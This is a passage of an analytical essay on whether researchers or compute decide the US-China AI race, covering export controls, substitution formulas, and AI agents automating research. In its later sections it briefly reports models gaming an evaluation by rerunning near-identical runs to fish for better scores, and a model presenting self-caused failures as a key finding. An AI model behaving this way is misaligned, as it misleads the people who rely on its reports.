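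In 1956 Qian became head of China's first missile research institute. He planned its work and taught rocketry to recruits, most of whom knew nothing about it. China launched its own copy of a Soviet missile in 1960. In 1964 it successfully tested a missile that its own engineers had designed, and in 1970 it put a satellite into orbit.

Qian had help. The Soviet Union supplied sample missiles, blueprints and advisers until 1960, other Chinese scientists also returned from abroad, and the government gave missiles priority even when the country was desperately poor. China would almost certainly have built missiles without him, though probably later. Even with him, China did not take the technological lead. It was the fifth country to launch a satellite on its own rocket, more than 12 years after the Soviet Union launched the first.

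Qian's deportation did no obvious harm to the United States, which had many other rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun and the team it had brought from Germany. Diminishing returns would explain why it helped China far more than it hurt the United States. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), adding one researcher to a programme of ten raises output about ten times as much as adding one to a programme of 1,000.

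### When a few people matter more than numbers

A few exceptional people matter most when a project depends on an insight that other specialists have missed. Before Frisch and Peierls did their calculation, hiring another thousand physicists might have added little, because hardly anybody thought a practical bomb was possible. They also matter when a field or national programme is new and few people can train others. Their importance fades as their students become teachers and the crucial idea becomes common knowledge.

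The number of workers matters more once people know roughly what to do and can divide up the work. Oak Ridge could make use of thousands of engineers and technicians at the same time, and no genius could have done their work alone. Where the number of jobs is fixed, as in American mathematics, even brilliant arrivals may add little to total research output.

A large population gives a country only a weak advantage when everything depends on one person. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 1.4 billion people would be about 6.05 standard deviations above the average and the best of 340 million about 5.82, so the larger country's best scientist would be only slightly more able than the smaller country's. The difference could be much bigger if ability is more unequal at the top than the normal distribution implies. The larger country's main advantage would be having about four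 times as many people at any given high level, which helps most when many of them can work on a problem at once and the country can pay for what they need.

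## Researchers, computing power and money in building frontier AI

AI researchers need computing power most, and a shortage of it may explain why China leads in researchers but not in models. About 1.2 leading AI researchers now work in China for every one in the United States. Yet American organisations produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones produced 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). China therefore produced about half as many notable models per leading researcher as the United States. The strongest public models are also American. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every model to lead the index since 2023 has come from the United States.

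Conference counts miss many researchers at secretive American companies, so they may understate American talent. But even if the two countries had equal talent, something other than talent would have to explain the American lead.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Later estimates fall mostly within that range. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own paper put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla, which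 makes the Firefox browser.

The gap sounds smaller as a percentage. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) puts the leading American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures don't form a single trend, because 6 percent in June could not have been a record low if the gap had already been 2.7 percent in March.

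Percentage gaps between models' scores are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, about 6 percent below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But it only matched o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI had released in April, so the 6 percent gap corresponded to a delay of more than seven months. The delay in months is the better measure because the index has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score would shrink the percentage gap but leave the delay unchanged.

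Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind for most of 2026. They do better on some tasks, and in June GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, topped a global ranking for programming by AI agents. The gap could grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it might reach nine months. He blamed export controls, China's immature chips and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

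### Compute and capital

The United States and China differ far more in compute than in researchers. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

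Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. That would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents, compared with 17.1 million worldwide. The smuggled amount could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million, and the high figure would bring China's total to nearly 3 million. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

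China's compute is also spread over smaller sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Training a model is easier when the chips are in one place, because they have to exchange data constantly.

The gap in money looks wider still. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Lynch cautions that these figures probably understate Chinese spending, because the state also invests through "guidance funds", which are meant to earn a return and serve government priorities. These funds put an estimated $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023, an average of $38 billion a year. Even if AI had received all $38 billion, the United States would still have invested more than five times as much as China.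 The average may be too low for recent years, but most of the money went to other industries.

Investment is partly a result of success, since investors favour companies that are already ahead. Revenue also widens the gap. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they have less to spend on the next model.

### Export controls on chips

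China could not have closed the compute gap by spending more, because the United States has restricted what it can buy. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher traces the controls to October 2022, when the Commerce Department cut off China's access to Nvidia's A100 and other high-end chips. A year later it extended the rules to related designs. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again in July.

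In January 2026 the administration began case-by-case consideration of licences for the H200, a much stronger chip. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

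By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing had withheld approval to import them in bulk, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Later that month Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China.

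An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong could have raised China's compute by roughly 30 percent. Part of the shortage is therefore Beijing's own choice, but only a small part, because even with those chips China would have had less than a quarter of the American total.

The US government has also moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). They include Malaysia, where data centres supply computing power to Chinese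 companies.

### How far researchers can replace compute

A large difference in compute matters less if good researchers can manage without it. Economists describe this with a *production function with constant elasticity of substitution*. In the idea production function, S stood for the number of researchers. Here research effort, F, takes its place and combines researchers with compute, K:

**F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · S^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

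γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula raises each input to a power that depends on σ, takes a weighted average of the results and then reverses the power. When σ is zero, the scarcer input sets the limit, as when a kitchen has ten cooks and one stove. When σ is very large, the inputs are interchangeable. At exactly 1 the formula as written breaks down, and economists use K^γ · S^(1−γ) instead.

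Suppose one country has 1.2 times its rival's researchers and 0.2 times its compute, with equal weights on both. These figures resemble China's position, with some allowance for chips rented abroad. If σ is 0.5, the power is −1, so effort is the inverse of the average of 1/0.2 and 1/1.2. That average is 2.92, which gives effort of 0.34. If σ is 1, effort is the square root of 0.2 × 1.2, or 0.49. If σ is 2, the formula averages the square roots of 0.2 and 1.2 and squares the result, giving 0.59. The last column shows how many researchers the country would need to match its rival without more compute.

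| Elasticity (σ) | Progress compared with the rival | Researchers needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 0.49 | 5 times the rival's |
| 2 | 0.59 | 2.4 times the rival's |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers would bring the country only to 0.40. The table also uses λ = 1, which means that progress is proportional to research effort. If progress is instead proportional to the square root of effort, the three results become 0.59, 0.70 and 0.77, so the country is still behind but by less.

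According to the formula with an elasticity of 1, the thought experiment in which the two countries exchange researchers would leave the country with less compute slightly worse off, at 0.41 of its rival's progress. If they exchanged chips instead, that country would make nearly two and a half times its rival's progress. On these figures, compute is a much larger cause of the technological lead than researchers are.

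That conclusion depends on equal weights and equally good researchers. At an elasticity of 1, the country would draw level if compute's weight were only about 10 percent. At that elasticity, the weight should match compute's share of research spending, which is far above 10 percent at leading laboratories.

The formula also covers only the search for better methods. A laboratory needs further compute to train the finished model and to run it for customers. A laboratory with a fifth of its rival's training compute would need methods five times as efficient to produce an equally good model.

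### Two estimates that disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more compute per employee if it can easily replace people with compute, and only slightly more if it cannot.

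Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other. In the example, the country with less compute would make 62% as much progress as its rival.

Their second estimate addresses the objection that experiments become more expensive as models grow. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it near full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Each of these experiments has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable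 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. If the two countries trained models of the same size, the country in the example would make only 20% of its rival's progress.

The data are too weak to settle the disagreement. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. The biggest problem is that the companies don't disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

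This assumption weakens the second estimate most, as they acknowledge, because it holds the number of frontier experiments constant. Since the second estimate also controls for training compute, and research compute is calculated as a fixed share of training compute, it can reflect only changes in staff numbers. The first estimate may wrongly attribute some purchases of compute to lower prices, because the companies bought more partly after discovering that larger models work better.

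Later papers have mostly made assumptions about substitution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1, but between different research tasks, not between researchers and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves the question open and cites Whitfill and Wu on how a lack of compute for experiments could hold research back.

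The disagreement between the two estimates matters more for China's future than for its present position. If researchers and compute are weighted equally, a 20 percent advantage in researchers doesn't make up for a fivefold shortage of compute under either estimate. In the future, China could catch up by training more researchers if the high estimate is right, but would need chips if the low one is right.

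### More from fewer chips

DeepSeek is the best evidence that good researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, which avoids most of the calculation. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process. They used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China with slower connections between chips. They wrote software that let the chips exchange data while calculating.

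DeepSeek reported that V3's training took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. The dollar figure excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. In January 2025 the company released R1, which it built by having V3 attempt mathematics and programming problems, checking the answers automatically and reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct ones.

R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index after about 4 × 10^24 calculations. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later in February 2025, scored 141.6 with roughly eight times as much compute. Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced the same month, scored 138.7 after an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 calculations, nearly 90 times as many as R1, but it was unusually inefficient, so Claude is the fairer comparison. By August OpenAI had released an open-weight model that matched R1 with about the same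 amount of compute, so American researchers can make efficient models too, though they have less need to.

China's advantage in efficiency also extends beyond one company. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November 2025 with only slightly more training compute than R1. CFR judges that later models from Moonshot and Zhipu perform about as well as DeepSeek V4 on most public tests. One would expect a country with many good researchers to have several laboratories of this standard.

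The short gap between American and Chinese models also suggests that progress depends on more than compute. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, if a country's best model depended only on its compute, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute would be about 16 months behind, and one with a seventh about 20. China is four to eight months behind, so something other than compute is making up more than half of the expected delay.

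Talent is the obvious explanation for how Chinese laboratories compete with American ones despite having less computing power, but copying could also explain it. Chinese laboratories can read American papers, see which approaches have worked and train on the output of American models. A cheap Chinese model trained on that output was built partly with American computing power. Copying helps a follower catch up faster, but it becomes less useful as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, so comparing national totals exaggerates their advantage in research.

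### What researchers' pay shows

American companies' pay offers suggest that a few researchers can be extremely valuable. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. A company would have no reason to pay one person that much if researchers were interchangeable or if only chips mattered.

Meta spent about $72 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, more than a thousand times the average annual pay it offered Deitke. A researcher who made that equipment even 1 percent more productive would be worth $720 million a year. Pay on this scale therefore shows that talent and compute make each other more valuable.

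The substitution formula gives the same result. At an elasticity of 1, one more researcher adds 2.4 times as much to progress in the country with more compute as in the country with less, and at 0.5, 12 times as much. American companies can afford to outbid Chinese ones partly because they have more chips for each new recruit to use. For the same reason, China's lead in researchers may be worth less than one would expect from the headcount, much as Soviet mathematicians added little to American mathematics when the number of posts hardly changed.

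### What the heads of Chinese laboratories say they lack

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and their use of data were each about half as efficient. DeepSeek released its R1 model six months later. Chinese researchers seem to have closed the gap in methods very quickly, while the chip shortage remained.

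Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that his team used most of its limited compute to serve customers, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next models. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent at most. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, told the same conference that the gap might be widening.

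Executives have an interest in blaming a model's shortcomings on a foreign government's export controls, which are not their fault. Tang also seems to have been too pessimistic, since his own company's model topped the programming ranking five months later. But DeepSeek's technical paper on V3.2 likewise attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute. None of these people named a shortage of researchers as the main problem, though they are in the best position to notice one.

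### Whether talent can end the chip shortage

The best counterargument in favor of talent is that chips also depend on scientists and engineers. American companies have more compute partly because Nvidia and its suppliers employed very good people for decades. China now leads the world in research on materials, chemistry and engineering, which chipmaking draws on. If its engineers learn to make advanced chips in quantity, the present shortage will only have delayed China, and talent will have decided the outcome.

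In the year before Nvidia prepared to export the H200, Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China by rated chip speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But this happened mainly because Nvidia's official exports had paused, and a chip's rated speed can overstate how well it works in practice.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei plans much faster chips by 2030, but export controls block the most important ways of increasing its production. The parts and machines Huawei lacks come from foreign firms that have spent decades refining them, and much of the necessary skill exists only in those firms' factories. A country that relies on published research and new graduates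 will acquire that skill slowly.

The forecast covers only a few years, and it would be wrong if Huawei obtained foreign memory or a Chinese company learned to make enough of its own. Beijing is keeping out 600,000 American chips, accepting weaker models now to give Chinese chipmakers customers and practice. This could work over ten or fifteen years. But the American lead in compute is likely to grow before it shrinks, and until then many of China's researchers will have fewer chips than they could use.

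## When AI systems do the research

A country short of researchers has always had to train more of them or recruit them from abroad. AI systems that can do research offer another way, because a laboratory with enough chips can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If the copies do good work, compute becomes a source of research labour as well as a tool for researchers. China could then train and keep more scientists than any other country and still not do the most research.

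### Adding people and machines

Suppose a country has H human researchers, and its laboratories set aside an amount of compute, C, to run AI researchers. If one AI researcher needs an amount c, the country can run C/c of them. Each may be worse or better than a person, so let each count as q people. A q of 0.5 means that two AI researchers get as much done as one person. The country's total research labour, L, is then:

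**L = H + q · C/c**

In this invented example, a populous country has 30,000 researchers and 200,000 chips, and a smaller rival has 10,000 researchers and 1 million chips. Each AI researcher needs ten chips, so the populous country can run 20,000 of them and the rival 100,000. The table shows each country's research labour as the AI researchers improve.

| Quality of an AI researcher (q) | Populous country | Rival |
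|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 32,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.25 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 110,000 |

The populous country has three times as many human researchers, but its rival can do as much research once an AI researcher is a quarter as good as a person. Using fewer chips per AI researcher has the same effect as making each one better, because the result depends only on q/c, the amount of human-equivalent work that each chip does. The two countries are level when q/c equals the difference in human researchers divided by the difference in chips, which here is 20,000/800,000, or one person's work for every 40 chips. As q/c rises further, the rival's advantage approaches five to one, the ratio of the chips, and the number of people hardly matters.

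Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Stewart's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. But a cheap model usually has a lower q as well as a lower c, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the research they could do.

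The formula relies on the strong assumption that AI researchers can do every part of the work. It also includes only labour, although both human and AI researchers need more compute for their experiments, as the earlier formula for substituting between researchers and compute implies.

### Results in mathematics

The most striking evidence that q is no longer small comes from mathematics. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set agents running an unreleased model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. One problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved within 88 hours that they can, with a fluid that starts at rest reaching unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Another 17 hours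 of work produced a version of the proof that a computer could check.

If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in about 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. No country could hire and organise that many mathematicians in four days. OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

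Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The staff chose the problems and told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also collected the most useful findings from each group and passed them on. A few good mathematicians could make all these decisions, which suggests that such projects don't need a large number of them.

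Human mathematicians also influenced the agents' project, which OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that traced back to Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. According to Scientific American, the pair had used Anthropic's models to develop an approach devised by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On 15 August, after about a year of work, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the equations for a fluid without viscosity can break down under an outside force. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw this work before its release, and acknowledges that the pair reached that result first. So a very small team with a good idea and good models could still make a major discovery without 10,000 agents.

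Mathematical proofs suit AI systems unusually well because a computer can check every step. Agents can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures without anyone reading them. Most research can't be checked this way, so a model's q may be much higher in mathematics than in other fields.

### AI's share of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI

At some AI companies, AI systems already write most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer now contributes eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without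 AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. The best model in April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance each method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute, or roughly $22 an hour. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

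OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) directly measures how much machine labour a laboratory uses. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. In the formula, C/c is now 3.1 times H, so total research labour is H · (1 + 3.1q). If q is 0.1, the agents add 31 percent to OpenAI's research labour. If q is about 0.65, they triple it, which would offset a threefold lead in researchers at a competitor without agents.

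Nobody has a good estimate of q for this work, and a single number may not describe it well. An agent can write code much faster than a person and then spend hours pursuing a bad idea.

The agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. A country with many researchers and few chips could not give them all this much AI, so agents probably widen the advantage of well-supplied laboratories.

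### Choosing directions and judging results

OpenAI's researchers still decide what to work on, which results to pursue and whether to release a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of what its agents produce. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen reports that by November, agents were finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models).

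Using agents well may be a scarce skill. Fortune (2026) reported that a few users seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. If that difference persists, the few people who can direct hundreds of agents could become more valuable than they are now.

Outside tests have found similar weaknesses. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models real tasks from their work at Epoch AI and graded them by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design feasible experiments. In one pilot study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so small a budget that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

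Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, drawing basic charts, because a model could do it acceptably most of the time.

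In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set two models a harder test. They gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of them. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5's working notes described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

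Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. This was a single task, and it may be unfair to expect a model to match in one attempt a method that took people many attempts to find. Still, the result is better evidence about AI research than a mathematical proof, because the models had to choose an approach, run experiments and judge noisy results.

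Anthropic tested its models' judgement more directly, using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A second model, given the outcome of the session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 percent of the time. Laboratories with excellent researchers therefore keep an advantage, because the models seldom improved on good decisions.

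It is uncertain how long that advantage will last. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, finds that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

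### When checking becomes the bottleneck

When one part of research speeds up, the slower parts limit overall progress. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. For science in general, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats checking AI-generated ideas as the most pressing problem for science funders.

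A lead in chips counts for less if people must do part of the research. In the example of the two invented countries, suppose that AI researchers are as good as people (q = 1) at most of the work but that people must do a fifth of it. The rival's 10,000 people can then support a total of only 50,000 researchers' worth of work. That total includes 40,000 AI researchers, and the other 60,000 add nothing. The populous country can use all of its 30,000 people and 20,000 AI researchers, so its total is also 50,000 and the rival loses its lead of more than two to one.

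If chips became plentiful in both countries, the more populous one would regain its full advantage. Its 30,000 people could support the work of 150,000 researchers, three times as much as its rival's could.

The rival can use all its AI researchers only if people need to do no more than about 9 percent of the work (10,000 out of 110,000). Anthropic suggests that setting directions may account for a single-digit percentage of the work in AI research, which would favour the country with more chips. But people also need time to check results, and checking takes longer because models tend to exaggerate their findings.

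Anthropic replies that most progress in AI has come from steady trial and error, with years between major new ideas, so each researcher could direct far more work than before even if models never acquire good judgement. This is a strong argument that AI will speed up research, but a weaker one that the number of researchers will stop mattering, because a country with three times as many people could have three times as many directing the models.

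### Who gets the AI researchers

People also have to build the first automated AI researchers. OpenAI believes it already has an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first country to build one could use the additional labour to improve its next models and extend its lead. Human talent might then matter most in the next few years, and its effects might last long after machines take over the work. But the relevant people are a few thousand employees of a few companies. China already has more leading human AI researchers than the United States, but American companies are still ahead in automating research.

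The formula is also too simple in using a single value of q, because some laboratories have better models than others. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was "significantly more capable" than anything OpenAI had released. A company can use such a model for its own research for months while everyone else uses weaker ones. Suppose the rival's AI researchers have a q of 0.5 and the populous country's have only 0.3. The rival then leads by 60,000 to 36,000, compared with 60,000 to 40,000 if both had the better model. The rival's government may also have some power over who uses the better model.

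Open-weight models have the opposite effect, since any country with chips can run them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the web browser Firefox for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A country with hardly any security specialists could buy that work. In the formula, a country with 1,000 researchers, 100,000 chips and a model with a q of 0.4 has research labour of 5,000, five times what its own researchers provide. The country would still have only an eighth of the populous country's 40,000, and without the chips it would gain nothing from the model.

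Open-weight models also lag behind closed ones. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a model six or seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. Open-weight models can therefore make up for a shortage of ordinary researchers more easily than they can put a country at the frontier.

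### Experiments in the physical world

AI agents can't do laboratory work by themselves. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours the reading and planning that usually take a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Doctors still have to test whether such a treatment is safe and effective, and running more agents does not shorten the time a disease takes to progress in a patient. Anthropic makes the same point about drugs whose effects appear only over decades.

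Automation should therefore reduce the value of scientific talent much less in some fields than in others. China's lead in research is largest in chemistry, materials and engineering, where people have to make things and test them. If AI systems produce more ideas worth testing, trained laboratory staff could become more valuable until robots can replace them. AI research takes place mostly on computers, so automation is more likely to reduce the value of China's lead in AI researchers.

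But AI systems that do research run on chips, which are physical products too. The United States has most of these chips for now, and a country that wants to catch up still needs engineers who can make them.

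## Who puts an invention to use

The fourth premise, that the technological lead brings control, depends on a country being able to use what it invents. A country that invents a better machine gains little wealth or military strength from it if its own factories and armed forces keep using the old one, while a rival may read the published results and build the machine in quantity. Jeffrey Ding has the most developed theory of this gap between invention and use, and argues that diffusion does more for growth than invention does.

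### Inventing and spreading

Ding distinguishes *innovation capacity*, a country's ability to produce things new to the world, from *diffusion capacity*, its ability to spread inventions through its own economy wherever they came from. The two usually go together, partly because an invention often depends on unwritten know-how that the inventor's neighbours pick up first, but a country can be much stronger in one than the other.

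Ding reasons that a general-purpose technology such as electricity raises a country's productivity only after many industries have adopted it, which takes decades. During that time other countries can learn the basic invention, so the inventing country loses its head start. He cites an estimate that rich countries owed 93 percent of their productivity growth to knowledge from abroad. The country that adapts the technology to the most uses gains the most, and for that it needs a broad base of competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. In *Transcript* (Kuo, 2025), a podcast interview, he said that leadership depends less on which country has the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on how well that Silicon Valley is connected to places like Iowa City.

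His best case is the United States in the decades before the First World War. It was far behind Germany in science, and by the start of 1914 only one American citizen, the physicist Albert Michelson, had won a Nobel Prize in science. German firms dominated the new chemical industry, but the Americans were better at spreading machine tools, which cut metal into accurate parts. Gunmakers used them first, then makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, and new engineering colleges trained people who could carry the methods from one industry to another. By 1913, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, output per person in the United States was 8 percent higher than in Britain, which had once been well ahead, and 45 percent higher than in Germany.

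The American case is good evidence that a country can become the richest large economy without leading in science. It is weaker evidence that diffusion was the reason, because the United States also had cheap land, plentiful coal and oil, and a huge home market.

### The Soviet "manpower gap"

In the 1950s many Americans feared the Soviet Union's scientists much as some now fear China's. Politicians and newspapers repeated the claim that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States. The historian David Kaiser traced the claim to the work of Nicholas DeWitt, a Harvard researcher who had warned that the two countries' degrees were hard to compare. Many Soviet graduates had studied by correspondence or trained for one narrow job.

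The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 seemed to confirm the fear of a "scientific manpower gap". Within a year Congress had approved about $1 billion for education, much of it for science, mathematics and foreign languages. American universities then trained so many physicists that, by Kaiser's account, more than 1,000 of them competed for 53 jobs through their profession's placement service in 1971.

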